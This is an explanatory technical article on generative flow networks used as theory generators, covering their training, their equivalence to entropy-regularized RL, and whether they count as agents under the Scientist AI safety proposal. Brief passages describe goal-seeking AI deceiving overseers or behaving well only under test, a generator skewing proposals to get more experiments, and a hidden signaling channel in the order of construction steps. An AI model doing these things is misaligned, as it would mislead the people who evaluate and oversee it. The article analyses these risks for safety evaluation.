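# GFlowNet theory generators: how they are trained and whether they are agents

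## What a GFlowNet theory generator does and why some call it an agent

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object one piece at a time. Its developers train it to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to a score they choose. The object may be a molecule, a graph of causes and effects, or a scientific theory. If it is a theory and the score measures how plausible the theory is given some data, the network is a theory generator, which proposes more plausible explanations of the data more often.

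Researchers disagree about whether such a generator is an agent, roughly a system that acts to bring something about. It follows a policy and learns from rewards, as agents in computer science do. But the result of its training is a probability distribution over theories, and people do not usually think of a distribution as having aims.

Whether a theory generator is an agent matters for safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that generates theories, answers questions with probabilities and is designed to have no goals. They trace much of the danger of advanced AI to goal-seeking. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and, while it is weaker than the people in charge of it, to deceive them. If a generator only samples theories, its users mainly need to check whether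 the samples are accurate, and tests can largely establish that. If it has goals, they also need a second system to screen its outputs, limits on what it can reach, and some distrust of good test results, since a system with a hidden goal may behave well during testing. These safeguards cost money and slow research, so anyone evaluating a theory generator needs to know whether it requires them.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

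Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) introduce the vocabulary in a tutorial, using the example of building a lego boat. The half-built boat is the state. Adding a brick is an action, and so is declaring the boat finished. A policy gives the probability of each possible next action in each state. In a GFlowNet, the same neural network computes these probabilities at every step, taking the current state as input. The reward is a non-negative score for the finished object, which is higher the more the object looks like a boat.

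These words come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. RL usually trains the system to maximize its expected reward, which in the lego example means finding the best boat and building it over and over. A GFlowNet is trained to build the whole range of boat-like structures, each with probability proportional to its reward.

The actions also differ from those of a robot or a game player. A robot's surroundings may respond unexpectedly, whereas adding a brick to a state inside the computer has exactly one result, which the rules of construction fix in advance. The tutorial therefore calls these actions internal. They construct things like thoughts, plans or explanations. The tutorial also treats the reward as internal, since it is a function the computer can evaluate any number of times, while an ordinary RL reward comes from outside. Most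 generative models learn from a finite set of examples and may memorize them. A GFlowNet can keep evaluating its reward function on new objects, so its training is limited by computing power, and it is more likely to fail because the network has not yet learned its target well enough.

### Why nobody can list the theories

For almost any set of observations, several theories remain compatible with the data. Bayesian inference deals with this by giving each theory a probability and updating it on the evidence. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability of the theory before anyone looks at the data. In Scientist AI the prior rewards brevity: it falls exponentially with the number of bits that it takes to write the theory down, so that each extra bit halves it. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to the data that scientists in fact observed. Together they yield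 the posterior, the probability of the theory once the data are in:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data)

For a single theory, the numerator, prior times likelihood, is often easy to compute. The denominator, P(data), is hard to compute because it sums that product over every theory under consideration, and there can be an enormous number of them. If a theory only states which of 30 candidate causes affect an outcome, there are 2 to the power of 30 theories, more than a billion. If it is a graph of causal arrows without loops, ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18 theories. Theories in ordinary language have no fixed length, so no finite list could cover them all. Even someone who knew P(data) would still have to find the few good theories among the rest.

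The standard way to avoid listing every theory is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that start from one theory, change it slightly at random, and favour changes that raise the score. MCMC uses only the ratio between two theories' scores, so it doesn't require the sum over all theories, and in the long run it visits each theory in proportion to its posterior probability. But Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that when good theories lie far apart with poor ones in between, a chain of small changes can take exponentially long to get from one good theory to the next.

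GFlowNets take a different approach, called amortized inference. Developers do the search once, while training a network, and the trained network then produces each sample in one short run. This saves computation only if good theories follow a pattern. For example, if three good theories stand in some regular relation, the network may predict where a fourth lies. Without such a pattern, the network has nothing to generalize from, and training it is as hopeless as running the chain.

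### From molecules to theories

GFlowNets began as a tool for drug discovery. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues wanted to generate batches of candidate molecules for laboratory testing. Because these tests are expensive, a predictive model supplies the reward during training. The model makes mistakes, so a batch of near-copies of its top-scoring molecule is risky. Standard RL tends to produce such a batch, because the policy with the highest expected reward builds the best-scoring molecule every time. They therefore sought a policy that samples molecules in proportion to their reward.

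They tried it on molecules assembled from fragments, a task with up to 10^16 states, where the reward was the predicted binding to a protein that plays a role in certain heart and respiratory diseases. They compared it with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and MARS, an MCMC method for molecules. The average similarity between pairs in each method's top 1,000 molecules, on a scale where 1 means the same structural features, was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 distinct core structures with a score above 8, against fewer than 100 for MARS. The experiment supports the claim about diversity, although the similarity figures average only three runs. It provides little evidence on whether the molecules would work as drugs, because all the scores come from a model that imitates a docking simulation.

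Extending GFlowNets to theories required only a different reward. Yoshua Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) noted in *GFlowNet Foundations* that if the reward is prior times likelihood, a trained GFlowNet samples from the Bayesian posterior. Diversity had previously been a hedge against an unreliable score, but here the samples must be diverse to represent a posterior that is spread over several theories.

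Jain and colleagues describe an early case, which Tristan Deleu and others built in 2022. Their GFlowNet starts from a set of unconnected variables and adds one causal arrow at a time, while a mask blocks any arrow that would close a loop. Every intermediate state is a valid causal graph, so building can stop at any step. A posterior is useful here because data often cannot decide between graphs. If two variables go up and down together, it is not in general possible to tell from observation alone which one drives the other, and a method that returns one graph has to pick arbitrarily. On problems small enough for an exact calculation, the network's probabilities for individual arrows came close to the exact ones. For larger problems there is usually no exact answer to compare with.

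In *AI Scientists*, an essay on his website that preceded the 2025 proposal, Yoshua Bengio turned this into an idea for safe AI. He called a network that samples theories from the posterior the "AI Scientist". He called a second network, which learns from the first to answer questions, the "AI Agent", because people can use answers to plan and act. The 2025 paper keeps the division between generating theories and answering questions, but presents the whole system as non-agentic. It names GFlowNets as one possible basis, while cautioning that researchers had tried these methods only on theories from narrow domains, short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate, and that nobody had yet shown how to scale them up.

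### Flow and the two policies

A policy that builds an object in steps can reach the same object by taking the steps in different orders. A molecule or a causal graph may have a vast number of possible orders, and a policy that ignores this will favour objects merely because they can be built in many ways.

The remedy gave the method its name. In *Generative Flow Networks*, Yoshua Bengio pictures water running through a network of channels. It enters at the empty starting state, divides at every junction and drains away at the finished objects. The water stands for unnormalized probability mass, and flow is the amount that passes through a state or along a step. At every junction the inflow must equal the outflow, and the flow into each finished object must equal its reward. The total flow that enters at the start, written Z, then equals the sum of all rewards. For a theory generator whose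 reward is prior times likelihood, Z is P(data), which could not be computed by listing every theory.

*Bifurcated Generative Flow Networks* (2024) gives two policies in terms of the flows. The forward policy builds the object, and the probability of a step is the flow along that step divided by the flow through the state it leaves. The backward policy takes a finished object apart, and the probability of undoing a step is the same flow divided by the flow through the state the step enters. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) treats it as more intuitive to define the two policies first and derive the flows from them, though the result is the same either way.

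Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that a forward policy of this kind produces each object x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the object's reward and Z is the flow through the starting state. They show by induction that the probability of passing through any state is its flow divided by Z. This holds at the starting state because every run begins there. For a later state, assume it holds for every state that leads into it. The probability of arriving from one of these earlier states is that state's flow divided by Z, times the fraction of its flow that goes along the connecting step. This equals the step's flow divided by Z. Adding up the incoming steps gives the later state's flow divided by Z. A finished object's flow is its reward, so its probability is R(x)/Z.

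### Four theories, worked by hand

For example, suppose an outcome has two candidate causes, A and B, and a theory states which of them affect it. The four possible theories are neither, A alone, B alone, and both. The generator starts with the empty theory, in which neither cause affects the outcome. At each step, it either adds a cause or stops, and it proposes the theory it has when it stops.

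Suppose the rewards are 1 for neither cause, 2 for A alone, 3 for B alone and 4 for both. These rewards could come from multiplying a prior that halves with each added cause, with weights 4, 2, 2 and 1, by likelihoods in the ratio 0.25 to 1 to 1.5 to 4. The theory with both causes has the lowest prior but the highest reward because it fits the data best. Training uses only the products, so any other prior and likelihood with the same products would lead to the same generator.

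The theory "both" has two construction histories, A then B and B then A. To find the flows, one has to decide how its reward of 4 divides between them, and that is what the backward policy settles. An even backward policy removes A or B with probability one half each, which sends 2 units along each route. The rest is addition:

- The state "A" must pass on 2 units to stopping there and 2 units to adding B, so its flow is 4.
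- The state "B" must pass on 3 units to stopping there and 2 units to adding A, so its flow is 5.
- The empty state must pass on 1 unit to stopping at once, 4 units to "A" and 5 units to "B", so Z is 10, the sum of the four rewards.

Dividing the flow of each step by the flow of the state it leaves gives the forward policy. At the start the generator stops with probability 0.1, adds A with 0.4 and adds B with 0.5. From A it stops with probability 0.5 and adds B with 0.5. From B it stops with probability 0.6 and adds A with 0.4. Once it has both causes, it can only stop. Multiplying along the routes shows how often each theory appears:

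| Theory | Reward | Route or routes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 2 | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both | 4 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.4 |

The probabilities are the rewards divided by 10, which is the posterior. A table this small doesn't require a neural network. A network becomes necessary when there are too many states to list, and it then has to estimate the same kind of numbers for states that did not appear in training.

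Without the backward policy, the generator would propose objects that can be built in several ways too often. Suppose each state gets the sum of all rewards still reachable from it, counted once per route: 6 for "A" (2 plus 4), 7 for "B" (3 plus 4) and 14 for the start. A policy that samples in proportion to these numbers proposes "both" with probability 8/14, about 0.57 instead of 0.4, because the reward of 4 counts twice. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues showed that this error multiplies each object's weight by the number of ways to construct it. For molecules, that number can grow exponentially with size, so the policy would mostly propose large molecules, even when small ones have higher rewards.

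The even split is a convention. A backward policy could instead send 3 of the 4 units of reward for "both" through A and 1 through B. The generator would then start by adding A with probability 0.5 or B with probability 0.4, and it would stop with probability 0.4 from A and 0.75 from B. The four theories would still appear with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) states that each fixed backward policy has exactly one optimal forward policy. Developers can thus influence the route by which a theory is built, but only the prior and the data determine how often a perfectly trained generator proposes it.

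### Sampler or agent

Those who consider the generator a mere sampler argue that if the posterior is the only solution to the training objective, a fully trained generator cannot prefer one theory to another for reasons of its own. Bengio wrote of the AI Scientist that "It has no goal and it does not plan." Bengio, Cohen and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that favours some outcomes in its environment over others, all else being equal, and argue that a network that only estimates probabilities does not do this.

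Those who call a GFlowNet theory generator an agent can cite the designers' own 2025 paper, which defines a policy as the strategy an agent uses to achieve its goals or maximize its rewards, and later describes a GFlowNet as a stochastic policy trained on a reward function. Under suitable conditions, GFlowNet training is also mathematically equivalent to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness. The 2025 paper contrasts a chess program, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that merely learns from observations. Raymond D, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replies that one could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and that it would become a player as soon as someone labelled its outputs "moves". Nothing inside the model would have changed, so the fact that a system looks non-agentic from some perspective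 is only weak evidence that it isn't an agent.

The objection is a good one, but it works against both camps, because neither calling an output a "classification" nor calling a step an "action" determines how dangerous a system is. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, an essay on the same forum, argues that whether RL makes a system more agentic is an empirical question, and that the word "agent" in textbooks has probably made people too quick to believe it does. The essay adds that avoiding RL doesn't guarantee safety either, since a model that has only learned to predict text might still seek power. The four-theory generator is a policy in the full technical sense, with states, actions and rewards, yet it consists of only seven probabilities and a stopping rule. Any danger from a large theory generator must therefore come from something this table lacks.

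A generator would call for extra safeguards if it chose outputs for their effects on the world beyond the theory that someone asked for. Those effects would then help explain why it produced one theory rather than another. Merely having effects is not enough, because every theory that somebody reads and believes has effects. Building theories in steps, learning from rewards and producing clever theories are not enough either.

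Suppose the four-theory generator starts to propose "both" 60% of the time, although the posterior probability of that theory is 40%. Training may have ended too early, in which case the generator is inaccurate and more training should correct it. But the generator may instead have come to favour whatever leads to more experiments, so that it proposes "both" because researchers who believe in two causes order another round. That would be worrying even if both causes turn out to be real. The proposals look the same in either case, so counting them shows the error but not the reason for it.

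## Comparing the training objective with reward maximization

A generator that proposes "both" 60% of the time may have been trained successfully on the wrong objective. The same rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce different generators under different training objectives, and one common RL objective makes the generator propose "both" close to 60% of the time even when training succeeds completely.

### Three objectives on the same four rewards

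The goal of reward maximization is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the sum over theories of each theory's reward times the probability that the policy proposes it. In the four-theory example, the highest possible value is 4, and a policy reaches it only by always proposing "both", whether it adds A or B first. The GFlowNet's expected reward is 3, so by this standard it is suboptimal.

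Entropy-regularized RL adds a bonus based on entropy, which measures how random a choice is. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of the option chosen. All figures here use natural logarithms, so a fair choice between two options has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693, and a certain choice has an entropy of zero. The entropy weight, also called the temperature, sets how much a unit of entropy counts relative to a unit of reward. With a weight of 1, the best policy takes each construction route with a probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward along that route. Developers who want probabilities proportional to R therefore supply log R as the reward, since the exponential of log R is R.

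This almost works, but it counts a theory once for every route that leads to it. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) trace this error on a small graph of molecules in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, and it also appears in the four-theory example. Two routes lead to "both", so the five routes have weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, which add up to 14 instead of 10.

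| Objective | Neither | A | B | Both | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Entropy-regularized RL, log R at the end | 1/14 | 2/14 | 3/14 | 8/14 | 3.29 |
| GFlowNet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.00 |

The figure of 8/14, about 0.57, matches the earlier result of counting the reward of "both" once per route. Entropy-regularized RL produces it because the entropy bonus applies to every choice along the way, including which cause to add first. A policy that takes either route to "both" with equal probability receives an extra 0.693 for randomizing the order. This has the same effect as raising the reward of "both" from 4 to 8, even though the finished theory doesn't show the order in which the generator added the causes.

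The error is much worse for larger theories. A theory with ten causes can be built in 3,628,800 different orders, while a prior that halves with each added cause lowers its weight by a factor of only 1,024 relative to the empty theory. The number of orders would outweigh the prior, so a plain entropy-regularized generator would prefer long theories to short ones that fit the data equally well, the opposite of what the prior is meant to do.

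Deleu and colleagues point out that the extra factor cancels when every object has the same number of routes. That would hold for a generator that always names exactly three causes, since each theory could then be built in six orders. It would also hold for a language model that writes theories from left to right, since each string of text has only one route.

Text brings the problem back in another form, however, because different strings can state the same theory. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues noted that one molecule can likewise have several descriptions in a standard text notation. If a generator treats "A and B" and "B and A" as separate strings, and each scores 4, it again samples the theory with probability 8/14. It would be sampling strings, rather than theories, in proportion to their reward. Dividing each theory's reward among its wordings would correct this.

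### Correcting for the number of routes

Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, removed the path-counting error by changing the rewards. Their theorem needs a fixed backward policy, written P_B. The RL problem then has these settings:

- A building step from state s to state s′ earns log P_B(s | s′).
- Stopping with a finished object x earns log R(x).
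- The entropy weight is 1, and rewards that come later count in full (RL often discounts them).

Under these settings the best policy of the entropy-regularized problem is the GFlowNet's forward policy.

The total reward along a route to x is log R(x) plus the logs of the backward probabilities. The exponential of this total is the route's weight, which equals R(x) times the product of those probabilities. That product is the probability that taking x apart with the backward policy retraces the route. These probabilities add up to 1 over all routes to x, so x receives a total weight of R(x), however many routes lead to it. In the example, the even backward policy gives each of the two routes to "both" a weight of 4 × ½ = 2, and together they have the correct weight of 4.

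Tiapkin and colleagues prove the result state by state, which also explains what the flow means in RL terms. The soft value of a state is the largest total of future reward and entropy that any policy can collect from there. To find it, work backwards from the finished objects. The worth of an option is the reward for the step plus the soft value of the state it leads to. Take the exponential of each option's worth, add them up, and take the logarithm of the sum:

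- From "both", the only option is to stop, so the soft value is log 4.
- From "A", stopping is worth log 2. Adding B is worth log ½ + log 4, which is also log 2. The soft value is log (2 + 2) = log 4.
- From "B", stopping is worth log 3 and adding A is worth log 2. The soft value is log 5.
- From the empty theory, stopping is worth log 1, adding A is worth log 4 and adding B is worth log 5. The soft value is log 10.

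The flows through these states in the earlier calculation were 4, 4, 5 and 10, so each state's soft value is the log of its flow. The best policy chooses each option with probability exp(w − V), where w is the option's worth and V is the soft value of the current state. At the start, this gives 1/10 for stopping, 4/10 for A and 5/10 for B, the same as before.

The general proof repeats this calculation with symbols. Suppose the soft value of every state that can follow s is the log of its flow. Then the step from s to s′ is worth log P_B(s | s′) + log F(s′), which equals the log of the flow along the step because P_B(s | s′) is that flow divided by F(s′). The flows along all steps out of s add up to F(s), so the soft value of s is log F(s), and the probability of each step is its flow divided by F(s). The claim holds for finished objects because their soft value is log R and their flow is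 R, so it follows for earlier states, one at a time, back to the start.

An RL researcher would interpret a state's value as an estimate of future success. In a theory generator, it is the log of the total unnormalized probability of the theories still reachable from that state, with each theory's probability mass split among the routes that lead to it. The derivation also explains why GFlowNet training formulas use logarithms. Earlier papers justified them only on numerical grounds, noting that flows near the start are much larger than flows near the end.

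Deleu and colleagues generalized the theorem to let developers spread the reward over the steps however they like, as long as the rewards along each route add up to the right total. This is convenient when every partial object is itself a theory, as in the four-theory example. The reward for each step can then be the log of the ratio between the new theory's reward and the old one's, plus log P_B, with no reward for stopping. Adding A first gives log 2, or 0.693, and then adding B gives log 2 + log ½ = 0. Adding B first gives log 3, or 1.099, and then adding A gives log 4/3 + log ½, or −0.405. Each route to "both" totals 0.693, the same as before, so the best policy is the same.

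### What the training value measures

The soft value at the start has a simple interpretation for any policy, including a badly trained one. Let q be the distribution over routes that the policy produces. Let p be the target distribution over routes, which one would get by drawing a theory with probability R(x)/Z and taking it apart with the backward policy. Tiapkin and colleagues show that

value at the start = log Z − KL(q ‖ p)

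KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q/p). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The rewards along a route are log R(x) plus the logs of the backward probabilities, which add up to log(Z × p). The policy's entropy contributes −log q on average, so the average total is log Z plus the average of log p − log q, which equals log Z − KL.

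For example, take an untrained policy that picks evenly among the options at each step. It stops at once with probability 1/3 and takes each of the other four routes with probability 1/6. The target probabilities are 0.1 for stopping at once, 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for each of the two routes to "both". The divergence is 0.212 and log 10 is 2.303, so the value is 2.303 − 0.212 = 2.09. A policy that always proposes "both" and picks the order at random has a value of 1.39, although it is the best policy under reward maximization.

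As long as nothing the generator does can change the rewards, log Z is constant, and training can raise the value only by bringing the generator's distribution closer to the target. The theorem's best argument for the designers of non-agentic systems is that maximizing the entropy-regularized objective is then equivalent to matching a fixed distribution, although it sounds like a search for high reward. A policy that concentrates on the best theory has a lower value than one that matches the target.

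The value is less reliable as a measure of how good the theories are. Tiapkin and colleagues show that the shortfall from log Z is at least as large as the divergence between the generator's distribution over finished theories and the posterior. A value near log Z therefore guarantees accurate sampling, but a low value doesn't show that sampling is inaccurate, because the generator may be proposing the right theories by unexpected routes. Suppose it proposes the four theories with the correct probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 but always builds "both" by adding A first. Measured against the even backward policy, its value is 2.03, which is lower than the untrained policy's 2.09, even though the untrained policy proposes "neither" more than three times as often as it should.

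### From trees to graphs with cycles

Researchers took about two years to find this correction. In 2021 Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that entropy-regularized RL samples objects in proportion to reward when the construction steps form a tree, meaning each object can be built in only one way. They also showed that the path-counting error remains on other graphs. Yoshua Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues concluded that GFlowNets and entropy-regularized RL coincide only on trees. *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) drew an analogy between the log of the flow and the RL value function, again for trees.

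Tiapkin and colleagues argue against the restriction to trees. They argue that the 2021 calculation was correct but assumed that intermediate steps earn no reward. On a tree, zero is the correct reward for these steps because each state has only one predecessor, so log P_B = log 1 = 0. On other graphs, the steps need the rewards described above.

They also found a problem with the 2021 experiments. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues had run PPO with an entropy weight below 1 and no rewards for intermediate steps, so their RL baseline was trained toward a biased distribution. This weakens the comparison on molecules, where PPO's top candidates were much more alike than the GFlowNet's. Part of that gap comes from the target the experimenters gave PPO, so it does not show that RL algorithms cannot produce a varied batch.

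To test the corrected version, Tiapkin and colleagues used Munchausen DQN, a variant of a standard RL algorithm, and compared it with three established GFlowNet training methods on three tasks:

- The first task used grids with two or four dimensions. The rewards peak near the corners, with wide stretches of very low reward in between. Each method trained on a million sampled routes, and the measure was the distance between the true distribution and the last 200,000 samples.
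- For molecules, they reused the 2021 protein task, in which each state allows between 100 and 2,000 actions. They measured how well the log of the reward correlated with the log of the probability that the generator gave to each test molecule.
- The last task was to fill in strings of 120 bits in any order, with a reward that falls as a string moves away from the nearest of 60 chosen strings.

When every method used the same fixed backward policy, the RL algorithm converged fastest on the grids. On molecules, it matched the rewards better than two of the GFlowNet methods and about as well as the third, and it found more distinct high-scoring molecules than any of them. On bit strings, it did about as well or better in all settings but one. When the GFlowNet methods could also learn their backward policy, the best of them did better than the RL algorithm on some grids. The grid results average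 only three runs, and the molecule correlations for the GFlowNet methods come from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little. The experiments still show that an off-the-shelf RL algorithm can train a GFlowNet about as well as the specialized methods.

Deleu and colleagues tested the equivalence more directly. They paired GFlowNet training formulas with the RL algorithms they had proved equivalent, and ran both on the same problems with corrected rewards. When sampling causal graphs over five variables, where the posterior can be computed exactly, the members of each pair behaved almost identically over 20 runs. On a larger problem, family trees of species, they measured the correlation between a tree's log-probability and its score. On the hardest of six datasets, one GFlowNet method reached 0.58 and its RL partner 0.61, while another GFlowNet method reached 0.86 and its partner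 0.85. The choice between the two GFlowNet methods thus mattered far more than whether a method was a GFlowNet method or its RL counterpart.

In 2025, *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* extended the theorem to graphs with cycles. A theory generator has cycles if it can delete a cause as well as add one. The state-by-state proof doesn't work on these graphs because they have no last state to begin from. A run can also pass through the same state twice, so flow is now the expected number of visits to a state instead of the probability of visiting it. The same rewards still lead to the same result.

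Later work treats the equivalence as settled. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) concludes that any RL algorithm that works with entropy regularization can train a GFlowNet with a fixed backward policy. *FlowRL* (2025) applies reward matching to reasoning in large language models. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) restates the theorem and trains this kind of sampler with PPO, the algorithm GFlowNets were contrasted with in 2021.

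### What is left of the claim that GFlowNets are not RL

The claim that GFlowNet training is not RL is true if "RL" means reward maximization. With the same four rewards, reward maximization gives a generator that always proposes "both", while the GFlowNet objective gives a posterior sampler, and more training does not turn the sampler into the maximizer. If "RL" includes entropy-regularized RL, the claim is false, at least when the backward policy is fixed. It is therefore hard to argue that a GFlowNet is safe because its developers did not use RL, since an RL algorithm could have produced the same network.

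Some of the risks of RL therefore carry over. Suppose a bug in the likelihood gives a nonsensical fifth theory a reward of 100. A reward maximizer would always propose it, and a GFlowNet would propose it 100 times out of 110. Sampling in proportion to a flawed score protects much better against small errors in the score than against large ones.

However, Tiapkin and colleagues could not extend the equivalence to a backward policy that the network learns during training. Learning this policy is common because it can speed up convergence, but it means the rewards for the building steps keep changing while the forward policy adapts to them. The researchers suggest treating this as a game between a player who sets the rewards and a player who responds to them, but they do not work out the idea.

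The theorem also assumes that every action has a single, predictable result. Deleu and colleagues report no consensus on how to guarantee that a correct policy exists when results are random and the same object can be built in several ways. The assumption hardly restricts a theory generator, because its designers write the construction rules. But the equivalence does not cover RL problems with unpredictable results, such as controlling a robot in the physical world.

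The equivalence tells us little about whether the generator is an agent with goals, even though entropy-regularized RL systems are standard examples of agents in computer science and the trained generator is identical to the best such system. Almost anything that makes random choices is the best policy for some entropy-regularized problem. For example, if each face of a fair die earns a reward of log 1/6 and the entropy weight is 1, the best policy is to pick each face with probability 1/6, which is what the die does. The same construction works for any set of fixed, non-zero probabilities. The rewards in the GFlowNet theorem are similar in kind. Their log P_B terms are there to make the best policy sample from the posterior, and do not represent anything that someone wants.

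*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) weakens the inference from RL to agency in a different way. It shows that one can achieve reward matching by transforming the rewards and evaluating a fixed policy that chooses at random, without the cycle of policy evaluation and improvement that most RL depends on. This is easy to check if the four theories form a tree, so that the generator may add B after A but never A after B. Multiplying each reward by the number of options at every choice on its route gives 3, 12, 9 and 24. The average result of choosing at random is then 18 from "A", 9 from "B" and 10, which equals Z, from the start. A policy that chooses its first step in proportion to 3, 18 and 9 stops with probability 0.1, adds A with probability 0.6 and adds B with probability 0.3. If it continues in the same way, it proposes each theory with its posterior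 probability.

RL is not the only field with an equivalent problem. *Your GFlowNet Secretly Learns an Optimal Transport Plan* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a GFlowNet problem with several starting points has the same solution as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Solving a problem from some field is weak evidence that a system has the features of other systems studied in that field.

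A reward-matching objective does not by itself mean that a system only samples. *SkillFlow* (2026) uses GFlowNet training, which has this objective, to orchestrate AI agents. The objects it samples are whole sequences of steps, and the resulting system directs agents that act. What the objects are and what happens to them afterwards matter at least as much as the objective.

### The reward exponent

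Developers often want a generator to concentrate on the best objects without giving up variety altogether. They raise each reward to a power before training, and the generator then samples in proportion to the result. This power is the reward exponent. In their molecule experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues used exponents of 4, 8, 10 and 16. On the four theories, the effect is large:

| Reward exponent | Neither | A | B | Both |
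|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.229 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.906 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

At an exponent of 8, the expected reward is 3.90 out of a possible 4, so the generator is close to a reward maximizer even though its training still matches rewards exactly. Matching and maximizing therefore differ by degree, and a developer can shift the generator toward either one by changing the exponent.

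SkillFlow proves that training with exponent β gives the same policy as entropy-regularized RL with an entropy weight (temperature) of 1/β. Its theorem concerns whole sequences of steps, so it does not account for the number of routes to an object. When objects have several routes, Tiapkin and colleagues warn that lowering the entropy weight alone introduces a new bias, because it also magnifies the rewards for the building steps. With an entropy weight of 1/8 and the step rewards unchanged, each route to "both" gets a weight of (4 × ½)^8, or 256, and B gets 3^8, or 6,561. The generator would propose B 90% of the time and "both" only 7%. Multiplying the step rewards by the entropy weight removes the bias and restores the probabilities in the table.

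A generator with a high exponent no longer samples from the Bayesian posterior, because it treats the evidence as several times stronger than it is. But a true posterior can be just as concentrated if there is enough evidence. Suppose the prior is flat, so the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the likelihoods of one dataset. If scientists collect eight independent datasets that each favour the theories in the same ratio, the likelihoods multiply, and the posterior for "both" is again 4^8 divided by the sum of the eighth powers, or 0.906. With the original prior and likelihoods of the four-theory example, eight copies of the data would give "both" a posterior of 0.999 rather than 0.906, because the exponent also raises the prior to the eighth power, while additional data leave the prior unchanged.

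An observer who saw only the proposals could not tell a posterior sampler with eight datasets from a generator that saw one dataset and used an exponent of 8, because each would propose "both" nine times in ten. Anyone inferring a generator's goals, or lack of them, from its behaviour therefore cannot conclude from a narrow range of proposals that it maximizes anything, or from a varied range that it samples faithfully.

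The two generators would respond differently to new evidence. Suppose one more observation doubles the likelihood of B relative to the other theories. The posterior sampler doubles the odds of B, and "both" falls from 0.91 to 0.83. The generator with the exponent multiplies the odds of B by 2⁸, or 256, and "both" falls from 0.91 to 0.04. An evaluator who can edit the data can therefore recover the exponent, though reading it in the training code is quicker for those with access.

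The exponent also amplifies mistakes in the score. If the reward for a theory is 50% too high, a generator with an exponent of 8 oversamples it by a factor of about 26 relative to correctly scored theories. A posterior sampler has the same weakness when it applies a faulty likelihood to eight datasets, because the error compounds with each one.

### Which part of the target is unique

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues base part of their safety case for Scientist AI on the claim that its training objective "has a single optimal solution", which training is more likely to approach with more computing power. They contrast this with current AI systems, which in some experiments became more prone to deception with more training. On this view, a hidden goal that changes the probabilities is a deviation from the optimum, and further training should reduce it.

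Training fixes the probability of each theory a GFlowNet theory generator produces, but not the probability of each route to it. Suppose the generator produces the empty theory with probability 0.1, A alone with 0.2, B alone with 0.3 and both with 0.4. The probability that it adds A first can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how the backward policy divides the reward for "both" between the two routes. If the backward policy always removes B from "both", leaving A, the generator's first step is to stop with probability 0.1, add A with 0.6 or add B with 0.3. After adding A, it stops with probability 1/3 and otherwise adds B. After adding B first, it always stops.

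Fixing the backward policy removes this freedom. Deleu and colleagues describe a principled choice by Mohammadpour and others, in which all building orders of an object are equally likely. This choice makes the flow as random as possible, and in the four-theory example it matches the even split. If the network instead learns its backward policy, many solutions exist, and training settles on one for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

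This freedom in the order of steps is harmless if users see only the finished theory. It could matter if another program reads the partial theories, or if the generator can call a tool before it finishes, because the order would then be an output that the objective does not determine. In principle, a generator could signal something by the order in which it adds A and B without changing its training loss. Nobody has reported this in a GFlowNet. Fixing the backward policy rules out such signaling for a perfectly trained generator, though Tiapkin and colleagues' grid results suggest that a fixed policy can slow some training methods.

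In graphs with cycles, the solutions also differ in route length. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* reports an experiment on orderings of 20 items, a space of about 2.4 × 10^18 states, in which the network learned both policies and a penalty discouraged long routes. With a strong penalty, the average route had 3.2 steps and the error in the average reward was 6.4%. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the average route grew to 7.6 steps and the error fell to 3.5%. The preference for shorter routes therefore affected which objects the generator produced, as well as how it built them. Adding a penalty for length, cost or time to a theory generator is likely to change which theories it produces too.

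Uniqueness also applies only to the exact optimum, and a generator can be slightly off in many ways. If a theory has a posterior probability of one in a million, a generator might propose it one time in a thousand while sampling everything else in the right proportions. It would then propose this theory a thousand times too often, yet its divergence from the posterior would be only about 0.006, which would be easy to miss amid ordinary training noise. More computing power should shrink such errors on average, but the objective gives no priority to the errors users would care about most.

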